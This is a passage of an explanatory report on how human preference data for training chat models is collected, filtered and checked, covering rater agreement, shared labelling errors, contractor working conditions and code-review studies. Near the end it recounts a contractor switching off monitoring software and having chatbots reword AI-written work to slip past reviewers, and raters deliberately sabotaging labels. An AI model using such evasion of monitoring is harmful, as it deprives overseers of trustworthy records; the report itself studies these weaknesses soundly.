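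Meta also added a step after the choice. Raters could improve the answer they had preferred, either by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three answers in a known order:

edited > chosen > rejected

This order contains three pairs instead of one. Editing also helps when both original answers are bad. If two programs crash, for example, a repaired version gives the reward model a better answer to learn from. Anthropic had offered some raters a similar option in 2022, but edits made up less than 10% of the data from its weekly rounds.

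An edit is limited by the rater's understanding of the problem. If the rater misses a bug, it will stay in the edited answer, which will still be ranked first.

Meta collected more detailed feedback when the model used tools such as a search engine or a program that runs Python code. These tasks involve several messages, so raters judged each message separately. If both candidate messages had major problems, the rater corrected one and the conversation continued from the corrected version, which kept an early mistake from spoiling later messages.

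Reading very long documents was so tedious that Meta found it largely impractical to have people label examples involving them, and it relied mainly on AI-written examples instead. Coding made up only 6.9% of the human comparisons. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for fine-tuning, partly because this was cheaper and did not depend on how much its raters knew about programming.

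### Specialists at Nvidia

Nvidia, the chipmaker, instead looked for raters who knew the subject. The result was *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Of these, 8,857 are about code and 4,918 about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The rest cover general tasks and languages other than English.

More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited the raters for code, who needed work experience in software engineering, and for STEM, who needed a relevant degree. About a quarter of the coding raters were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt.

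Three to five people judged each pair of answers independently. They used a six-point scale, from −3 if the first answer was much better to +3 if the second was, and could also mark that neither was valid. Each rater had to justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines for the wider project also asked raters to score each answer from 1 to 5 on scales including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, and to tick boxes for specific faults such as incorrect or missing information. Raters then explained each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other answer. They could use a search engine to check facts, but not AI tools. For code, Nvidia asked them to consider whether a program was correct, had enough comments and followed an accepted style.

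The answers came from 17 models, none of which was the one Nvidia later trained, so raters were not judging the latest policy each week. Nvidia used the data to train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 Turbo grades out of 10, rose from 8.29 to 9.24. A fixed dataset can evidently support at least one useful round of training, but this result does not show how long the data would remain useful as the policy changed.

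### What agreement after filtering measures

To clean the labels, Nvidia first removed every task on which any rater had marked both answers invalid. For each remaining task, it kept the three labels closest to each other. If those three differed by more than 2 points, it removed the task. Otherwise, it averaged them and rounded the result.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement on what was left with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In the version they used, larger disagreements count much more:

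kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between raters on the same task) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.897 for code, 0.894 for STEM and 0.890 overall. Values above 0.8 usually count as strong agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to the recruitment standards, the monitoring of raters and the filtering.

The filtering alone guarantees a fairly high kappa. Three labels that span no more than 2 points have an average squared difference of at most 2.67. The final code labels have a standard deviation of 1.92, which implies an average squared difference of roughly 7.4 between labels from unrelated tasks. Kappa would therefore be about 0.64 or higher even if every remaining set of three labels disagreed as much as the rules allow. The reported 0.897 is well above that minimum, so the remaining raters did agree closely, but it cannot be compared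 directly with agreement rates from projects that kept every label.

Filtering works well against random errors, such as a rater misreading the scale, but it can make shared errors worse. Suppose five programmers compare two programs, and the second has a subtle bug. Three miss it and prefer the second program because it is tidier, giving it +2, +2 and +3. The two who find the bug answer −2 and −3. The procedure keeps the first three labels, drops the two correct ones and records a final preference of +2 for the buggy program. Dropping the correct labels also raises the measured agreement.

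Nvidia's reward models give some indication of what the code labels measure. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored 54.8% on its coding questions, barely above chance. One trained only on the STEM comparisons, which excluded tasks that required coding, scored 66.7%. These scores are consistent with a test of 42 coding pairs, in which case the gap would be five pairs.

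Results were similar on a larger test, RM-Bench. Across all subjects, the model trained on code comparisons scored 94.0% when the correct answer was also the longer or better formatted one, but 52.2% when the wrong answer had that advantage. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak coding results to their instructions, because the benchmarks measure only correctness, while their raters also had to weigh comments and style, which matter in real software.

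If that explanation is right, the raters may have noticed most of the bugs and deliberately weighed them against readability, or they may have missed many. Neither kappa nor the benchmark scores can show which, because neither measures how often the preferred program in the dataset worked. Finding that out would require running the programs.

### How little companies disclose

According to Lambert, a typical small contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibrating the instructions, and buyers expect to throw away more of the early data than of the later data. They have to book raters weeks in advance for coding and mathematical reasoning.

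Public information about these contracts is scarce. Even Meta, which has published more than most, gave exact counts of comparisons for every Llama 2 batch but only percentages by subject for Llama 3. The Llama 3 paper does describe the editing step, the filter and the removal of the margin, so *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, overstates the case when it reports finding no information about how Meta used its preference data in the work that followed Llama 2.

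HelpSteer3 is the most detailed recent protocol, but it documents a dataset, not the full training of a commercial chatbot. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is also unknown.

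## Labelling the same answers twice: what disagreement between raters shows

Developers often rely on agreement between raters to check preference data, as Nvidia did, because they can calculate it without knowing the right answer. Several research teams have tested what agreement measures, either by having people label existing pairs again or by examining the individual labels behind a published dataset.

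### The answers, the raters or the question

Raters may disagree because two answers are hard to compare, because the question is unclear, or because the raters themselves differ. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement in labelled data, divides the causes in much the same way and notes that the resulting variation can be random or systematic.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these causes. They took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data, and had two of 33 computer science students judge each pair. Each student judged the same answers in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and said whether the chosen answer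 was a little or much better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

Neither ratings nor comparisons produced clearly better agreement. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. Two students gave the same verdict in 59% of direct comparisons, and in 54% of cases when the researchers inferred preferences from the ratings. For chat answers, this experiment showed no sign that people make comparisons more consistently than ratings, which is the usual argument for using comparisons.

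The format did affect which items the students disagreed on. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' scores differed by at least 3 points. The sets of ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends mostly on the format and on who does the labelling.

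Individual students expressed the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time. Nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from people's ordinary inconsistency.

The researchers varied who did the labelling by using language models with up to 8 billion parameters. These models mostly agreed with each other more than the students did, and they disagreed on almost entirely different items than the students did. Newer models also agreed more than people did in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82% of comparisons between research ideas, while two people did so on 44%. Most of that difference came from ties, since the people directly contradicted each other on only about 10% of pairs and the models on about 7%. Two models may share mistakes, so their higher agreement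 does not show that they are more accurate.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how often people repeat their own choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and ten of them returned three days later to judge some of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when the original preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, but these groups are too small to be sure the difference is real.

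These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what a stranger wanted. A rater who picks a favourite answer four times out of five would make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The 68% rate is not far above the 60% that Dsouza and Kovatchev found across two formats, so ordinary inconsistency may explain much of what looked like an effect of the format.

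*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

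An unnoticed swap does not prove that the first choice was arbitrary, because participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some of their justifications described the answer they had originally picked. But the result weakens the case for using written reasons to check preferences, as Nvidia did, because people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made. Wu's participants also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

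### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. They call such responses non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contains many of them, and that developers should check whether a response expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They place responses on a range:

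| Type of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task or a misused scale | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Use it for training |

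Four consistency checks have been proposed for raters' preferences, and a genuine preference should pass all of them. Raters can judge the same item again later, judge a reworded version of the same request, see two answers in the opposite order, or judge several items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from people in many countries. They found 44 cases in which someone had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not apply to PRISM as a whole. The classification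 also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content.

PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

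The most consequential finding concerns what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's ratings

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the result for 18.6% of prompts.

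That percentage is hard to reconcile with the counts in the paper's appendix. The majority changed for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (about 11%) when only the consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Together, the two counts come to almost 19%. The filter alone therefore probably changed the majority for closer to 11% of prompts.

Variance within a theme is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. A rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe prompts will have a high variance, so the filter may remove some discerning raters along with the erratic ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models.

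Having raters label a few items twice is cheap. By one estimate, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. The same source acknowledges that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test while judging something other than what the developer intended.

### Random error and shared error

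Random and shared rater errors affect a reward model very differently. Random errors fall in either direction and average out over many labels. Shared errors are those most raters make in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not remove them.

Working conditions could lead raters to make the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged stress may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper offers a hypothesis, a model and a plan for an audit, but no data from raters. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation.

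Their model does show why a large workforce doesn't remove the bias that stress causes. If stress affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects. Shared conditions also make the data less informative than its size suggests. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

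The Bradley-Terry formula shows how each kind of error changes the reward. Suppose one program works, another has an obvious bug, and careful raters choose the working program 90% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Now suppose that misclicks and lapses of attention flip 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring the working program becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

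and the gap shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The reward model is less confident, but it still prefers the right program. It would do so at any rate of random flipping below 50%.

Next, suppose the bug is hard to see. The 70% of raters who miss it prefer the buggy program because it is tidier, and the 30% who find it choose the working program. The gap is now ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of the buggy program.

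| | Random error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the working program | 74% | 30% |
| Reward gap | 1.05 in favour of the working program | 0.85 in favour of the buggy program |
| Chance that a majority of three raters is right | 83% | 22% |
| Agreement between two raters | 62% | 58% |

A majority vote reduces random error but makes shared error worse. Collecting more labels also makes the wrong estimate more precise, which gives the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong choice. The 95% margin of error around the 70% preference for the buggy program is about 9 percentage points with 100 labels and about 1 point with 10,000.

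Wu's experiments with reward models support the first half of this example. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data with different shares of the labels flipped at random, then estimated how much flipping would halve the average reward gap. The estimate was 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by less than one percentage point, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the smaller reward gap.

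Labelling errors did more harm when they were concentrated on close pairs than when they were random. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model disagreed with a model trained on the original labels on 40% of choices. When Wu flipped 30% at random, it disagreed on only about 20%. Real raters are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

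### What an agreement rate can certify

The two kinds of error produce almost the same agreement rate in the example, 62% and 58%, because the formula p² + (1 − p)² gives the same result when p and 1 − p are swapped. Raters who choose the better answer 90% of the time agree with each other 82% of the time, and so do raters who choose the worse answer 90% of the time. InstructGPT's agreement rate of about 73% would fit raters who were right either 84% or 16% of the time, if their choices were independent and all pairs were equally difficult.

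A high agreement rate shows that raters are applying a similar standard and that their labels contain a pattern that a reward model can learn. A low rate for one rater can be a sign of carelessness or a misunderstanding, but it can also mean that only that rater found the bug. Agreement rates can't show that the shared standard is the intended one or that the preferred answers are correct. Showing either takes evidence from outside the group of raters. The 70% in the example is invented, but professional reviewers do miss bugs.

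### Keeping disagreement or settling it

Many disagreements do not involve an error at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual labels in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the second of which is an earlier Nvidia dataset. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases where they expressed only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then examined samples of these pairs for possible causes, and could assign more than one cause to each pair:

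| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Invented facts or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers assigned these causes by interpreting the answers, and they agreed only moderately with each other. Still, preferring a short answer to a long one is not a mistake, and averaging the votes does not reveal a correct length. Yet standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. This made the models better at identifying pairs that people would disagree about.

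For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected new data on what pooling can hide. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. A system that kept only the most popular answer would discard the others. The paper's opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

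The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The written justifications are better evidence, because some give coherent local reasons for accepting an answer that was not the most popular. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and one trained on the participants' votes could give similar scores to two popular answers without discarding either.

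One practical reason to hold raters to a single standard is that a chatbot needs a consistent policy on when to refuse a request. Raters who apply different policies will teach it an unpredictable mixture. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends specific guidelines for such conflicts, with calibration tasks and regular audits to catch raters whose standards drift. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models performed substantially better on benchmarks when their training data was verified and followed clear labelling rules. But benchmarks that mark one answer in each pair as better will favour models trained on a single standard.

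How to treat disagreement between raters can depend on the question. A program's output is either right or wrong, and a vote among raters is a poor way to find out which. But how much explanation should accompany the program depends on the reader, so disagreement about it is useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues add that developers should check that individual raters have stable preferences before tailoring a model to them.

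Developers can postpone the decision if they store every rater's label instead of only the average. Zhang and colleagues could do their analysis only because the datasets' creators still had the individual labels and supported their release. Nvidia had originally left the pairs with the most disagreement out of HelpSteer2.

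## The contractor workforce of 2026

Storing every rater's label preserves individual judgements only if the raters made those judgements themselves. On 22 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that companies had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their work on OpenAI's models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with contractors, who spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press.

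### Dismissals at OpenAI's suppliers

InstructGPT had about 40 raters. OpenAI's current projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to one of the documents. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes one project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes from beginning to end, and rate and critique the replies. Their tasks include training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

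Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch AI use. The reviewers' instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, including translation tools and the writing assistant Grammarly. They also may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because these "are not reliable". They look for a pattern of clues, such as repetitive words, frequent em dashes, or tasks finished very quickly. They must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

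Most of these clues appear in written text, so the method is weakest for comparisons, in which the rater only chooses between two answers. A reviewer can examine a critique several sentences long, but for a comparison can see only how long the rater took to choose.

Two of the contractors told Cox that people had lost work for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI after needing "a little boost", and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Contractors also post examples in Slack, a workplace chat service, and ask whether AI wrote them, and one said the answer is usually yes. These accounts don't establish how often contractors use AI, because the examples they post already look suspicious.

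Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies raters to AI developers. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's summary of the article (2026).

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West made an early measurement of the practice in 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, they paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30% when workers received no instructions about using AI. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made it harder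 to copy and paste.

These figures do not apply to 2026. Mercor's raters sign contracts and work under monitoring software, so they have more to lose if they are caught using a model than a crowd worker paid for one summary does. But today's models are much better at the work, so they are more tempting to use and their use is harder to detect.

### What a copied label records

When a rater pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice, the developer receives the chatbot's judgement recorded as a person's. If the chatbot judges the pair correctly, the label may be better than the rater's own would have been. If it misses a fault, everyone who consults it is likely to submit the same wrong label. This risk is greatest when raters consult the model being trained or a closely related one, because a model that makes a mistake may also fail to detect it.

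Suppose raters compare two programs, one of which has a bug. Working alone, 70% choose the program that works. A popular chatbot misses the bug and prefers the other program. The table shows what happens if 30% of the raters stop giving their honest judgement:

| What the 30% do | Labels favouring the working program | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 70% | 0.85 in favour of the working program |
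| Choose at random | 64% | 0.58 in favour of the working program |
| Choose the program they think is worse | 58% | 0.32 in favour of the working program |
| Copy the chatbot | 49% | 0.04 in favour of the buggy program |

The buggy program would draw level only if half the raters sabotaged their ratings, and random choices alone would never put it ahead. Copying puts it ahead once more than 29% of raters do it. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox of doing what the middle rows describe, choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor was unsure how much this mattered when hundreds of others were rating too, and in the example one saboteur among hundreds makes almost no difference.

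The agreement rate might not reveal the copying. When nobody copies, two raters agree 58% of the time. If 57% of raters copy, only 30% of the labels are for the working program, but the agreement rate is still 58%. If even more raters copy, the agreement rate rises above 58%.

Press coverage of the dismissals has focused on a different risk, model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text get progressively worse. This risk applies most directly to text that raters write, such as demonstrations, since a comparison adds a choice to the training data but no new text. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) points out that the 404 Media report does not prove collapse in OpenAI's systems.

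Developers often use AI judgements on purpose, and some give raters approved AI tools to help them find mistakes. The developer then knows which labels involved which model and can test those labels separately. When raters use AI secretly, the developer doesn't have that information, and it pays an expert's fee for a judgement it could have generated itself.

### From the AI company to the rater

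AI companies hire some trainers directly. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a Canadian graduate who joined xAI to train its chatbot, Grok, after months of looking for media work. But much of the work goes through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake. Dzieza (2026) gives the fullest account of these intermediaries in *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers.

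Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reported in the New York Times article *The work of helping AI destroy work* that Mercor now pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. In November 2026, the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that it now serves other businesses with the same experts it uses for the leading AI companies.

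Clients can leave quickly. OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale AI by June 2025, after Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) describes concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' AI development through Scale. Mercor lost Meta as a client after a data breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

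Such concerns help to explain why intermediaries tell raters so little. The workers Dzieza interviewed knew their projects by codenames and their customer only as "the client". Their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, even colleagues, who the client is if they find out. One man marked, to the millisecond, when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking, and could only guess that he was helping a chatbot hold more natural conversations. InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, could ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room.

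Recruitment is largely automated. A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting, which led her to Mercor's site, where an AI named Melvin interviewed her on camera and asked specific questions about her résumé. Mercor later offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She applied for dozens of its projects and got three. Automated interviews give companies little reason to limit the number of applicants, and contractors cost nothing while they wait for work.

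Raters now do much more than choose between answers. They write prompts that the client's model cannot handle, ideal answers to those prompts, and rubrics for grading other answers. Some teams of professionals spend days producing the emails, forecasts and slides of an imaginary company for a model to work with. OpenAI and Handshake have also asked contractors for real files from past jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which draws on a report in Wired, OpenAI supplied a tool for removing confidential information from these files.

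Some contractors still compare answers. In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, raters write a prompt in their field, rank the answers and explain the ranking. They judge helpfulness first, as InstructGPT's raters did for the training data, then accuracy, then harmlessness. Mercor's raters should avoid yes-or-no or very specific questions, because these limit the depth of the answer. This produces richer answers to compare but excludes many of the questions whose answers are easiest to check.

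Pay varies with the skill a project requires:

| Work | Reported pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing ChatGPT conversations | Above $50 an hour on some assignments | International Business Times |
| Copywriting work advertised to Katya | From $45 an hour | Dzieza |
| Tagging Instagram videos through Mercor | $21 an hour, later $16 | Dzieza |

Some people earn considerably more, including a playwright who told Dzieza of making $10,000 a month. The work does not always use people's qualifications. One journalist told the Reuters Institute that he used none of his journalism skills in his job, which was to check AI-generated videos for visual errors and inappropriate content.

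### Projects that stop and clocks that speed up

Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. People across the industry told Dzieza that such stops result from how AI companies buy data. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a supplier for chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, then wait while the developer tests its effect on the model. The developer may then want something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer, the supplier's original price no longer covers them, so the supplier cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Buying in batches suits the developer but makes the work hard for contractors to plan around.

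Improving models also made the work harder for a linguist who had written rubrics for a year. His job was to find questions that the model could not answer. Late in 2025, the model began to handle even obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best before the project ended.

In November 2025, Mercor closed a project in which thousands of people tagged Instagram videos for Meta. It invited them to a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* quotes Mercor's explanation that the change would bring "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". A worker on both projects told Dzieza that the job was identical. Nova had no team leaders at first, and Mercor had removed the help and support channels, so people had nobody to ask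 whether they should start work or repeat their assessments. These workers were labelling videos rather than rating answers, but any labelling project depends on people being able to find out what the instructions mean.

Surge AI's workers sometimes lose their jobs without explanation. They log in to its platform, Data Annotation Tech, and find no tasks. If poor work was the reason, they never learn what was wrong with it, whereas new raters on OpenAI's summarisation project got feedback from the researchers.

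Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. Mercor records working time with a program called Insightful, which monitors everything a person does on the computer and prompts anyone who stops typing for a few minutes. Workers can lose pay for time the software classes as unproductive. Companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating with AI.

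The software can also encourage raters to work in ways that make its records misleading. A screenwriter called Chris feared losing the job, so he turned Insightful off while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he exceeded the target time. As a result, it recorded fewer hours than he worked. If many raters do this, an unrealistic target will look achievable. Unusually fast work also becomes a weaker sign of AI use, because a careful rater who reads the instructions off the clock seems fast too.

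The clearest case linking time pressure to AI use is that of a retail expert whose task was to write requests that a model would fail to answer. Mercor cut the target time per task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, the monitoring software, and asked Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT how to word a request that they couldn't answer. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, make it sound more human. Her account shows how a worker can evade both the monitoring software and a reviewer looking for stylistic clues, but it is only one person's account, so it doesn't show how often shorter time limits lead to AI use.

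Mercor told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected the terms of a full-time job. By March 2026, workers had filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in six months, arguing that its control over them makes them employees rather than independent contractors. Surge and Scale have faced similar suits.

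### Google's raters

Google's raters gave similar accounts of deadlines in 2025 and said they were assigned subjects they did not know. Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former workers for the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. They worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company, and assessed answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and AI-written summaries of search results. Generalist raters earned at least $16 an hour. "Super raters", some of whom had specialist knowledge, earned at least $21. GlobalLogic started with 25 super raters in 2023 and expanded to almost 2,000. By September 2025, layoffs had left about 1,500 raters across both groups.

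One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, during which she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words, sometimes more. The change made her doubt the quality of her work. Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than speed, then criticized for being too slow. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Checking facts takes time, so ratings probably became less accurate, but the accounts don't include measured error rates from before and after the limits changed.

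GlobalLogic had several people rate the same answer and held meetings when they disagreed. According to one worker, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the rating. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that such discussions can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. If one rater gives in, the recorded ratings agree even though the raters' independent judgements differed, and the rater who gave in may have been right.

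Google replied that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". By this account, Google uses the ratings to evaluate its products, not to train them. Workers described a wider role. One chose between pairs of answers according to guidelines, the same task that produces training comparisons elsewhere. Jackson-Artis also edited answers and entered information into the model. Google did not explain in its statement how it used that work, or whether the ratings influence which version of a model it develops further. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

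However Google used the ratings, some raters had to judge subjects they did not know. Until December 2024, Google's contractors could skip prompts that needed knowledge they lacked, as InstructGPT's raters could. Google then told them to stop skipping such prompts, even on healthcare. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. One super rater said he received several questions a day that he was not qualified to judge, including recent ones on astrophysics and mathematics. Jackson-Artis had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she had no expertise in the subject.

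Google could use the notes to discount these ratings or send the answers to a specialist. But the notes help only when raters recognise the limits of their knowledge, and a rater who is convinced by a wrong explanation has no reason to write a note.

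## Code reviewers who missed the bugs: OpenAI's CriticGPT study

OpenAI's code reviewers had better conditions than Google's raters, who often lacked both time and knowledge of the subject. The reviewers knew the programming language, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) measured how often they found a deliberately inserted bug, and compared them with the language models ChatGPT and CriticGPT. The researchers simply asked ChatGPT for a review, but they had trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques, or lists of specific faults in an answer. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

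### Why experienced programmers missed bugs

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time, usually because the text was not in English or the task was broken, so hardly anyone declined because they did not understand the program.

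McAleese and colleagues read the reviews and offer three explanations for the missed bugs. They think the main reason is that people working without AI help wrote short reviews, with fewer comments than the models made, and so had fewer chances to mention the bug. Many tasks also required knowledge that the reviewers lacked, for example of a particular Python library. Finally, some of the bugs were hard to spot.

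This ranking is the researchers' judgement, which they did not test, for instance by paying for longer reviews or matching reviewers to libraries they knew. They are also confident that some people could outperform the models. But these reviewers were representative of the experienced contractors who worked on ChatGPT, so the bugs they missed are a fair guide to what ChatGPT's raters were missing.

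### An earlier trial with summaries

OpenAI had already tried helping raters with AI-written critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), raters looked for faults in summaries that each covered one aspect of a story or article. Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a model trained to imitate human ones and could adopt any of them with a click.

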